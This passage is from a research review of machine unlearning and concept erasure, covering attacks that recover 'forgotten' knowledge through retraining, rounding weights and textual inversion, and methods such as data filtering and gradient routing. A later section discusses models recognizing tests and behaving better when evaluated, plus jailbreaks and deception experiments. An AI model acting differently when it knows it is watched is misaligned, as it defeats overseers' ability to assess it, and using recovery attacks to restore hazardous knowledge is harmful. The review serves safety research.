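$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. One of their examples is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning had fully removed the answer, the weights would give no hint of which year was right.

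Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, and split them at random into a set $T$ and a set $V$.
2. Make the model unlearn both sets.
3. Retrain the model on $T$.
4. Test it on $V$.

The retraining data doesn't contain the answers to $V$, so if retraining brings those answers back, the weights must still have held them. The resurfacing attack in LACUNA and Guo and colleagues' test on athletes use the same method, although the athlete test had only three sports as possible answers.

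Deeb and Roger used three methods (RMU, training on wrong answers, and Gradient Difference) to make Llama 3 8B unlearn facts it had learned in ordinary training. These included the years of historical events and a filtered version of the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge. They applied each method to the facts written as plain text, then retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 questions after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

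The ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 75% and the unlearned one scored 66% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained 82% of the original's lead over guessing. Either way, most of the information had survived. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining brought back much of what the model should have forgotten.

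The results were different for randomly generated birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. For comparison, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining on $T$, so a recovery rate below 35% is close to what complete removal would produce if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a shallow way that is easier to reverse. If so, tests on freshly taught facts, which are common in this field, make unlearning look more thorough than it is for facts learned in ordinary training.

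In another experiment, the researchers knew roughly where the facts were stored. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half still held whatever it had learned. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on part of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. Retraining can therefore restore access to facts the model still stores, even when it hides only some people's birthdays and keeps giving other people's.

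A failed attack is harder to interpret. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on $T$ might not restore $V$ even though $V$ was still there. The design also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because practicing one half of a skill usually teaches some of the other half.

### Relearning in networks whose weights can be read

In a large model, researchers infer from behaviour that knowledge survived. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks small enough to inspect the knowledge directly. Each network learned to judge whether a list of true-or-false inputs satisfies a formula such as

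$$(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_5 \wedge x_6 \wedge x_7 \wedge x_8) \vee \dots,$$

which is true if all the inputs in at least one bracket are true. Each bracket, or clause, plays the part of a concept. After training, some neurons have large positive weights on exactly the inputs of one clause, so a researcher can see which clauses the network knows. Other neurons suppress false alarms.

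The researchers erased a clause by gradient ascent, by subtracting a task vector, or by training a fresh student network to imitate the original on data without the clause. They then trained each network further for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded when it again recognized at least 80% of the inputs that satisfy the erased clause. The table gives the share of runs that reached this threshold and the median number of epochs they took.

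| Erasure method | Further training on the erased clause | On other clauses only | On all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100%, 7 epochs | 46%, 37 epochs | 100%, 9 epochs |
| Task vector | 100%, 10 epochs | 83%, 14 epochs | 100%, 10 epochs |
| Distilled student | 100%, 17 epochs | 0% | 0% |

The other clauses in these runs used different inputs from the erased one, so training on them could not have taught it. The erased clause came back because gradient ascent had barely changed the pattern of weights that encoded it. The cosine distance between the patterns before and after erasure was 0.000, where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. The erasure had changed the network just enough to stop it from recognizing the clause. In the student, the distance was about 1.

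The network erased by gradient ascent needed 10 fewer epochs to recover the clause from target data than the student, which resembles a never-trained reference. But the student is an imperfect reference because it seems to have been unusually hard to teach. It never recovered the clause from the full data, even though that data included it. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its neurons had settled into an arrangement with little room for another clause. An ordinary network trained on the other clauses from the start would also be a useful comparison.

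When clauses shared inputs, training on the other clauses restored the target clause more often, in 83% of runs after gradient ascent and in all runs after task-vector erasure. The student recovered the target clause in 6% of runs, near the end of the 60 epochs.

### Does recovery retrace the erasure?

Unrelated training might restore a clause by accident, if the erasure was so shallow that any small disturbance could undo it. Or it might reverse the erasure systematically. To tell these apart, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes in each neuron's weights for each clause. Let $d_0$ be the change that would turn the erased weights back into the original ones, and $d_f$ the change that further training actually made. They split $d_f$ into a part $d_f^{\parallel}$ along $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

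$$\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert}.$$

After task-vector erasure, this fraction averaged between 0.91 and 1.00. Random changes would average about 0.42 for clauses with four inputs and 0.29 for clauses with eight, so random drift is a poor explanation. The results were less consistent after gradient ascent. The averages for the target were mostly close to 1, but some for the clauses to keep were between 0.7 and 0.85.

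The measure has two weaknesses. It ignores direction, so a change further from the original weights would score as high as a change back toward them, though the return of the clause makes a move back more likely. The inputs within a clause also have interchangeable roles, so erasure and further training may each raise or lower all their weights together, which would make the two changes parallel whether or not one retraces the other. Further training also moved the weights for the clauses to keep about as much as those for the target, which fits a general reversal of the erasure better than a return of one clause. Kodama and colleagues leave open whether any of this applies to large models.

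### Relearning from harmless data

Language models also recover forgotten material when trained on data that doesn't contain it, which researchers call benign relearning. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, attributed the effect to topic because text about Harry Potter seemed to restore forgotten Harry Potter trivia better than text about wizards in general, and filler text did worst. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that the three sets of text differed in size, so the models had trained for different numbers of steps. When they equalized the number of steps and took each run's best result, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

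Yoon and colleagues think that the form of the sentences matters more. They made a language model unlearn 10 of 200 invented authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names with one of two kinds of data:

- other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born;
- questions asking for the full names of different authors, worded like the forgotten ones.

Training on the similarly worded questions restored more names than training on the questions about the same authors, for all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, a few training steps on the similarly worded questions restored names, while the questions about the same authors restored none.

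This result is striking because the questions about the same authors often contained their names, which were the answers, yet training on them restored the names less than training on data about other people. Unlearning seems to have suppressed the model's response to one form of question, and training on that form removed the suppression. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity by how many characters must change to turn one sentence into another. The data about other people had a similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, compared with 0.23 for the data about the same authors. This is a crude measure of syntax, but they also tested the explanation by rewording the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning, which made the names much harder to bring back.

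### Facts that return when their neighbours are repaired

A language model retrained without the invented authors recovers none of them from harmless data, so the whole return counts as retained knowledge. Real facts help to predict one another, and a reference may work some of them out. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, allow for this in knowledge-graph embeddings, which are models that store a vector for every entity and every relation. In one common design, the model believes that entity $h$ has relation $r$ to entity $t$ when

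$$\lVert \bar e_h + w_r - \bar e_t \rVert_1$$

is small, where $\bar e_h$ and $\bar e_t$ are the entities' vectors scaled to length 1 and $w_r$ is the relation's vector. For the Space Needle's city, the vectors for "Space Needle" and "located in" should add up to roughly the vector for "Seattle".

They removed 10% of the facts from two large graphs, then continued training on true facts that included none of the removed ones. A reference model, retrained from scratch without the removed facts, received the same further training. They call recovery beyond the reference model's "leakage" and calculate it with the same double difference as in the horse example, but with scores based on how highly the model ranks each removed fact.

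On one graph, a method called GraphDPO initially looked successful because it ranked the removed facts nearly as low as the reference did. After further training, it regained 76% of the knowledge it should have erased, beyond what the reference regained. Fazel and colleagues reported the most damaging of 48 training set-ups for each method, so this is a worst case. On the other graph, the figure was 31%.

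Most of the forgotten knowledge returned through changes to the entities' vectors. To make the model forget the tower's city, an unlearning method moves the vectors for "Space Needle" and "Seattle". The model also uses these vectors for other facts, such as the tower's opening year, so its recall of those facts gets worse. Further training repairs this damage by moving the vectors back, which also restores the forgotten city. In this case, collateral damage causes the relearning, since an edit that left the other facts intact would give later training little to repair.

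Fazel and colleagues used this idea to build a method that predicts how later training will move each vector and chooses edits that should still work afterward. The method reduced leakage by 46% to 82% compared with the better of two existing methods, but some leakage remained.

### Image generators

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Unlearning* that concepts erased from Stable Diffusion can return when the model trains on other subjects. In one test, they erased "golf ball" and then trained the model on ten other subjects, starting with closely related ones such as golf clubs and golf tees and ending with a piano keyboard. They told the training-image generator to leave out golf balls and used a classifier to discard any image that still contained one.

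The results in *The Illusion of Unlearning* are more mixed than the summary in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which describes a revival with every method tested. After erasure with ESD-u, further training raised the share of images with a recognizable golf ball from 0% to 54%, compared with 98% for the original model. The share rose from 0% to 15% after MACE, from 1% to 11% after UCE, and from 0% to 4% after Receler, a method that adds small trained components to the network. For "dog", it rose from 18% to 100% after ESD.

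Screening the images rules out the possibility that the model relearned the concept directly from them, but it could still have reconstructed the concept from related ones. A generator that had never seen a golf ball might draw something similar after learning about driving ranges and tennis balls. The experiment didn't include a model retrained without the concept, which would have shown how often this happens. The differences between erasure methods are better evidence that the concept survived erasure. Each erased model trained on the same images, so it is hard to attribute the 54% after ESD-u to reconstruction when the figure after UCE was only 11%.

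The small return after UCE doesn't mean that UCE removed the golf ball. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested UCE with textual inversion, which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains only a new input vector, in effect an invented word, until the model draws the target. The table gives the average percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the requested concept, for ten objects, including golf balls, and three artists' styles.

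| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, textual inversion | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

Lu and colleagues distinguish avoidance, in which the model steers away from a concept it can still draw, from destruction, in which it becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. UCE and ESD mostly seem to cause avoidance, while the effect of gradient ascent looks more like destruction. The methods that resisted textual inversion also did the most harm to unrelated concepts, so part of their resistance may come from general damage to the model.

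Textual inversion also needs a reference for comparison, because it was designed to teach image generators new things, such as a user's own pet. An erasure method that resists textual inversion may still fail another test. When the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest, the target was recognizable in 21% of images after STEREO, compared with 3% after gradient ascent. Some of the information about the target came from the original model's partly denoised image.

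Training a model directly on the erased concept is the easiest way to bring the concept back, but the results are the hardest to interpret. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes a test in which researchers froze six erased models and trained small added matrices on pictures in Van Gogh's style. After 100 training steps, each using one picture, five of the six models produced the style in more than 80% of images, including one that had produced it in only 1% before. The sixth, AdvUnlearn, still suppressed the style in 72.5% of images. People routinely use such matrices to teach image generators new styles, so a model never trained on Van Gogh's work might have learned the style nearly as fast.

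### The part played by token embeddings

Most erasure methods for language models change the MLP blocks. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that concepts return partly because these methods ignore the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector before the first block. Their method, EMBER, finds directions shared by the vectors of related tokens, such as "Hogwarts" and "wand", and subtracts those that belong to the concept. For token $t$, the edit is

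$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i,$$

where $F$ is the set of directions linked to the concept, $Y_{i,t}$ is how much of direction $z_i$ the token's vector contains, and $\delta$ sets the strength. The edit changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

They erased 18 concepts, trained the models on paragraphs about each concept, and tested them with multiple-choice questions. The clearest comparison is for RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, because accuracy after erasure was almost the same with EMBER (22.2%) as without it (22.8%). After further training, accuracy rose to 47% with EMBER and 70% without it. When EMBER was combined with another method, which edits the MLP blocks along learned directions, accuracy rose only 6 points, to 35%.

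The 23-point difference after RMU shows that the embeddings matter for relearning, but not that they store the missing knowledge. If the vector for "Hogwarts" no longer carries much meaning, learning from a paragraph about Hogwarts will also be harder. The paragraphs may also have taught the model some of the answers, and there is no comparison model trained without Harry Potter to measure how many. Such a model would help with both problems, since it would have to learn what "Hogwarts" means from the same paragraphs.

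### Recovery by rounding the weights

Rounding a model's weights adds no information to it, so any knowledge that returns must still have been there after unlearning. Companies often round weights to save memory. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both numbers round to 0.3, so rounding undoes the change to that weight. A weight that moved from 0.34 to 0.36 would round to 0.4 instead of 0.3, so rounding would increase the change from 0.02 to 0.1.

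*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. This average covers methods that also protect the model's other abilities, which tends to keep the changes to the weights small. In a test in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding increased what models remembered after SimNPO on all four measures, in one case from 0 to 71, but slightly reduced it on all four after RMU. Yet retraining recovered most of the knowledge after RMU in Deeb and Roger's experiments, so RMU had not removed it there. A model may pass the rounding test only because unlearning changed its weights more.

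### Return to the old site and return elsewhere

Comparison with a reference can show that knowledge survived, but not where. In three cases, the original site still held most of what was needed for the concept. Rounding undoes some of the edits at that site, the displaced vectors in the knowledge graphs moved back, and the old pattern of weights in Kodama and colleagues' small networks had barely changed.

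The weights that change during relearning need not be the ones that hold the knowledge. In the Van Gogh test, all the changes were in the added matrices, but these may only have reconnected the painter's name to weights that could still produce the style. The attack in LACUNA changed only the last two layers, where no personal details had been planted. To locate the knowledge, an experimenter could delete the old site completely before further training and see whether the concept still returns faster than in a reference model with the same deletion.

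Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They trained small language models to label names of people, places and organizations in text, then deleted the half of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the overall labelling score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining.

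The concept seemed to have moved after retraining. Before the deletion, the last layer contained 22% of the neurons most sensitive to place names, more than any other layer. After retraining, it contained 9%, and layer 4 had the most, with 20%. Neurons that came to represent the concept tended to have responded to something similar before. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" now also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus".

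Here the concept would have returned at a different site, which counts against the assumption that deleting a site prevents a concept from returning. It doesn't show that the concept was spread over many sites from the beginning, because place names may have depended on one set of neurons before the deletion and on another after retraining.

There is also little reason to think the concept survived the deletion. Lo and colleagues retrained the models on labelled examples of the same task they tested, and the original model had needed only three epochs to learn it. Without a never-trained model for comparison, two epochs could be the normal time to learn the task. Their measure of sensitivity ranks the neurons against one another, so some will always rank highest, even in a network that barely represents place names. In DistilGPT2, another small model, the neurons chosen for place names can't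 have been the main site of the ability, because deleting them lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

*Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) uses ten rounds of deletion and retraining to test whether deception is localized in DistilGPT-2. Each round used a sparse autoencoder to find features more active on false statements than on true ones, deleted up to 50 of them, and then trained the model on false statements for five epochs. The deception score fell after each deletion and recovered during training. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed and that the model regenerates it through other pathways.

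The training may simply have taught the behaviour again. It used 1,000 false statements and nothing else, which would probably make almost any language model produce more of them. The deception score is also a poor measure of behaviour, because it compares a feature's highest activation on false statements with its average activation on true ones. A maximum normally exceeds an average, so even a feature that responded equally to both kinds of statement would get a high score.

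Over the ten rounds, the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, also rose from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko attributes this to entanglement between deception and general language ability, but most of the rise came during the training on false statements rather than immediately after the deletions. Repeating the same training on a copy with no deletions would show how much of the rise the training causes by itself. Kapelko also proposes deleting random features, which would show whether the features chosen for deception matter more than others.

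## Safety claims that rest on targeted edits

Suppose a company discovers that its language model knows how to make a virus more infectious. Its engineers trace the knowledge to part of the network, edit that part and test the model again. The company may then argue like this:

1. The dangerous knowledge was at a certain site in the network.
2. The engineers edited that site.
3. The edited model shows no sign of the knowledge in any test.
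4. Therefore the model no longer has it.

A company could argue the same way about a tendency, such as deceiving users. Either way, the conclusion needs four premises that the steps leave out:

- The tests measure the danger itself and not just something that resembles it.
- The edit removed the knowledge and didn't merely suppress it.
- The knowledge won't return when someone trains the model further.
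- The edit didn't harm anything else that safety depends on. For example, a model that can no longer recognize a dangerous experiment may help with steps it would previously have refused.

None of these four premises is about where the knowledge was stored, so if they all hold, the location doesn't matter. The location only gives a reason to expect the edit to hold up on untested questions, and that reason is weak when edits far from the traced site work almost as well.

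The premises matter to different degrees depending on what people can do to the model:

| Deployment | What the edit must withstand | If the edit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, users can only send text | Rewording, repeated sampling, indirect questions | The company can withdraw the model |
| Hosted, customers can train it | The same, plus training on data the company can screen | The company can withdraw the model |
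| Public weights | Any further training or change to the weights | Nobody can recall the copies |

The company's own updates add a risk in every row, because ordinary training on unrelated data can restore suppressed knowledge. A hosted model therefore needs retesting after each update, even if no customer can train it.

### Removing hazardous knowledge after training

*The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced RMU, set the pattern for this work in 2024. Its questions are only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so they test the first premise indirectly. Some can also be guessed from the length of the answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. An edit that only stopped a model from choosing the longest answer could therefore lower its score without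 removing any knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. In one, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The other has 1,076 questions, and the model scores each answer separately, so it can't compare the options.

Deeb and Roger's retraining experiments showed that RMU mostly fails the third premise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that current unlearning methods in general also fail after a few steps of retraining, and attributes this to how models are organized. If that is right, a developer has to act while the model is still learning.

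### Leaving the knowledge out

The simplest way to act earlier is to filter the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for hazardous biology in two stages:

1. They had a language model compile a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in, which settled the matter for about 92% of documents.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and kept those it judged harmless.

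The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the list flagged, about 8% of those in the main training phase. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to score each answer separately. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, over ten times as much as the edited models could withstand. The edited models were made with circuit breaking, which trains small added matrices to turn the activations for harmful text away from their original directions. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't give the filtered models any hazardous knowledge.

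Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt, while circuit breaking made models worse at using it. No defence, including filtering and circuit breaking together, worked against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because anyone who can find the text can read it without the model.

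The researchers also tried teaching models false biology during training, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to overwrite than ignorance. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The documents may have familiarized the models with biological language, which helps with guessing.

A safety claim based on filtering the training data does not depend on where the network stores hazardous knowledge. Because the filtered model never trained on the removed documents, it is also the baseline with which researchers ought to compare an edited model. But the developer must choose the topic to filter before an expensive training run, and the model will still learn from any hazardous documents the filter misses.

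When a model has already learned the knowledge, distillation offers something like a fresh start. The developer makes the model unlearn the knowledge, then trains a new network to imitate that model's outputs. The new network has no obvious way to acquire knowledge that the first model holds but never expresses. Of the methods Kodama and colleagues tested on small networks, distillation also best resisted relearning.

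O'Brien and colleagues report that a 2025 proof of concept for language models by Lee and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied planted facts) used networks of up to 500 million weights and up to 500 steps of retraining. The new network needs its own training run, and it will probably also copy any collateral damage that shows in the first model's outputs.

### Confining the knowledge during training

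Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a model learn the dangerous material but directs it into weights that the developer can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking) and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology, then treated the articles in three ways:

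- For articles labelled as biology, the model used all its weights to make predictions but updated only the reserved ones.
- For a random 10% of the other articles, it ran with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- For the remaining articles, it trained normally and could update any weight.

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. They compared the result with RMU and with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much retraining each model needed to predict biology articles as well as a model trained on all the data.

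| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 |

RMU had left much of the knowledge in place, since models that had never read the biology articles needed about seven times as much retraining as the RMU model. SGTM did as well as the strict filter, but deleting the reserved weights also made the model slightly worse at everything else, which could slow its relearning. To account for this, Shilov and colleagues retrained filtered models from earlier checkpoints that were as weak on general text as the SGTM model. SGTM's advantage over the weak filter then disappeared in the later stages of retraining, so SGTM is better described as matching a filter than as beating one. It also makes training on general text 5% to 6% less efficient.

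The model trained with the weak filter, which removed biology articles, was also worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though it was trained on all of those articles and never edited. Learning biology evidently helps with these subjects. If an edit that removes biology also makes a model worse at medicine, some of that collateral damage may come from losing this help. Comparing the edited model with one never trained on biology would show how much harm the edit itself did.

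*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes the newest version of the idea, GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules). GRAM adds a group of extra neurons to every MLP block for each sensitive subject, and the developer can delete each group separately. The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general data and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. Deleting a subject's neurons lowered performance on it nearly as much as never training on the subject, and further training on malicious data recovered little. After MaxEnt, an unlearning method for finished models, the same attack restored performance almost to the level of a model trained on everything.

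One training run gives 16 versions of the model, since each of the four subjects can be on or off. Producing them by filtering the training data would take 16 runs. A hospital laboratory could use a version that includes virology, while the public gets one without it.

Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. After removal, larger models fell further behind models of the same size trained on everything, but they were still better at the removed subject than smaller ones. A safety claim usually concerns absolute ability, such as whether the model can help someone build a weapon, so a widening gap doesn't guarantee that a larger model lacks that ability.

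### Is confined knowledge localized by construction?

Controlling which weights can change during training partly settles where knowledge is stored. If only the reserved weights could change when the model trained on a biology article, whatever it learned from that article must have gone into them. This is far better evidence than tracing a finished model. Boglioni and colleagues used the same technique to plant personal details in known weights for LACUNA.

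The other weights may still contain some biology, because articles on medicine also teach some, and under SGTM most such articles could update any weight. Labels can also be wrong. In *Localization By Design via Semantic Dropout Masks*, guydar defines localization as isolating "all and only" the weights that correspond to a behaviour, an ideal that real methods can only approximate. Controlling the updates comes closer to isolating only the weights that correspond to biology than to isolating all of them.

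Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets out. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with reserved weights for Spanish, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. This unlabelled text came to 144 million tokens and could update any weight. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

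$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

With filtering, the leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage under SGTM was low because unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights. Once labelled text has made those weights good at Spanish, other Spanish text also updates them most strongly. Cloud and colleagues had predicted this effect and called it absorption. The effect was stronger in larger models, over a range from 8 million to 64 million weights.

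Spanish is probably an easy case because it has many words that English lacks, while biology shares most of its vocabulary with medicine. GRAM gives some evidence on harder subjects. When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels, deleting a module removed much more of the subject than filtering did. But they hid the labels at random, and a real classifier is more likely to miss whole categories, such as slang or unusual file formats. They list such errors as an open problem.

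Another method they tested makes the claim true more directly. They trained a base model on filtered data, then trained a separate set of small added matrices (LoRA) on each sensitive subject. Deleting the matrices returns exactly the base model, which was never trained on the labelled text. LoRA did about as well as GRAM in most tests, but it isolated subjects less well when labels were missing, and performance fell when several sets of matrices were active together.

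Of the three meanings of "localized", these methods most directly build in editable localization, because the network is trained to work without the part that the developer will delete. Developers still have to measure whether information about the subject also exists elsewhere in the network. All of these methods also require the developer to name the subject before training. This is easier for virology than for deception, which has no vocabulary of its own and can appear in documents about anything.

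Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a plain account of GRAM, says that some dangerous capabilities might be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, go further and claim to prove that any eraser that makes activations fully independent of a harmful concept must either replace every activation with the average or distort the activations even more than that would. If so, perfect erasure would destroy all the harmless information too.

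The theorem is false as stated. The four points $(\pm1, \pm1)$ from earlier, labelled with the product of their coordinates, are a counterexample. Setting the second coordinate to zero makes the label unrecoverable, moves each point by a distance of 1 and keeps the first coordinate. Replacing every point with the average also makes the label unrecoverable, but it moves each point by $\sqrt2$ and keeps nothing. Perfect erasure can therefore preserve harmless information. Neither the theorem nor Wang and colleagues' bound on damage to neighbouring concepts settles whether a particular subject can be separated, so that has to be tested experimentally.

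Yang and colleagues found that interventions which assume harmfulness lies along a few directions often failed against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also observed that circuit breaking, which did better against unfamiliar jailbreaks, can make the model produce random or repeated text, which a test that counts only harmful answers would score as a success.

### Edits as evidence about a model's behaviour

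Researchers also edit models temporarily to learn how they would behave outside a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

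The natural conclusion is that awareness of the test had been hiding misbehaviour. Collateral damage could produce the same result, because subtracting a direction also changes whatever overlaps with it. Tests of misalignment tend to involve temptations and moral dilemmas, so a direction that separates tests from ordinary conversations may also contain some of the model's concern for ethics. If so, subtracting it could make the model behave worse even if the model still knew it was in a test. Several controls would help to exclude this:

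- Subtract random directions with equal strength. If 6% of the responses were then misaligned, only 2 of the 8 percentage points would be specific to the chosen direction.
- Subtract directions for related concepts, such as being watched or facing a moral choice, and compare the effects.
- Subtract the original direction in situations that the model doesn't take for a test. Its behaviour there should stay the same.
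- Check that the model still performs ordinary tasks as well as before.
- Leave the activations alone and make the scenarios more realistic. If the misbehaviour also rises then, the edit is unlikely to have created it.

Even with good controls, the 8% rate doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. The edit was only a partial fix, so the model may still have had some awareness of being tested, and the test scenarios are not a fair sample of what users ask. A rate that stayed at 0% would have been harder to interpret, because the model could represent being tested in a way the subtraction missed.

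When an edit meant to remove knowledge damages a model, the model can look safer than it is, because it may fail questions due to the damage even if it still has the knowledge. Damage from an edit meant to reveal misbehaviour tends to make the model look less safe than it is, which is a less dangerous mistake for a company deciding whether to release it.

The question has become more pressing as models have become more aware of tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its automated audits, and a judge score each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus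 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

The post mainly criticizes the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Measuring the effect requires changing the awareness and observing the behaviour, with controls like those above.

In practice, such results support only part of a company's safety argument. One of the eight numbered claims about misalignment in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and the alignment assessment is one of four lines of support for that claim. One limitation is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Other events can also outweigh the assessment. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic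 harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

### What targeted edits are still good for

Editing a model takes much less compute than training a new one, and it can address dangers that nobody foresaw when choosing the training data. A change to the activations is also easy to reverse, because it leaves the weights unchanged. For a hosted model, an edit that only makes misuse harder may be enough when combined with other safeguards.

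O'Brien and colleagues found some support for combining defences. Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them more resistant to prompts with worked examples and to attacks on their activations. The main weakness of filtering is that models can still use hazardous text in the prompt, and circuit breaking made them worse at doing so.

A second safeguard adds less protection if it fails on the same requests as the first. For example, if a classifier misses 1 in 100 harmful requests and an edited model answers 1 in 10 of the requests it should be unable to answer, then 1 in 1,000 harmful requests gets through when the failures are independent. They may not be independent, because an unusual wording could defeat both safeguards. If the weights are public, an attacker can also remove the classifier and retrain the model.

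Developers don't yet control access to dangerous knowledge by removing it from models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users have direct access to Mythos. GRAM could in principle replace this arrangement with versions that contain different knowledge, but Anthropic has not used it in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues still have to work out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions.

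Anthropic's interpretability team is meanwhile prioritising other uses of its methods. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a shift away from the long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and towards research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team is concentrating on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

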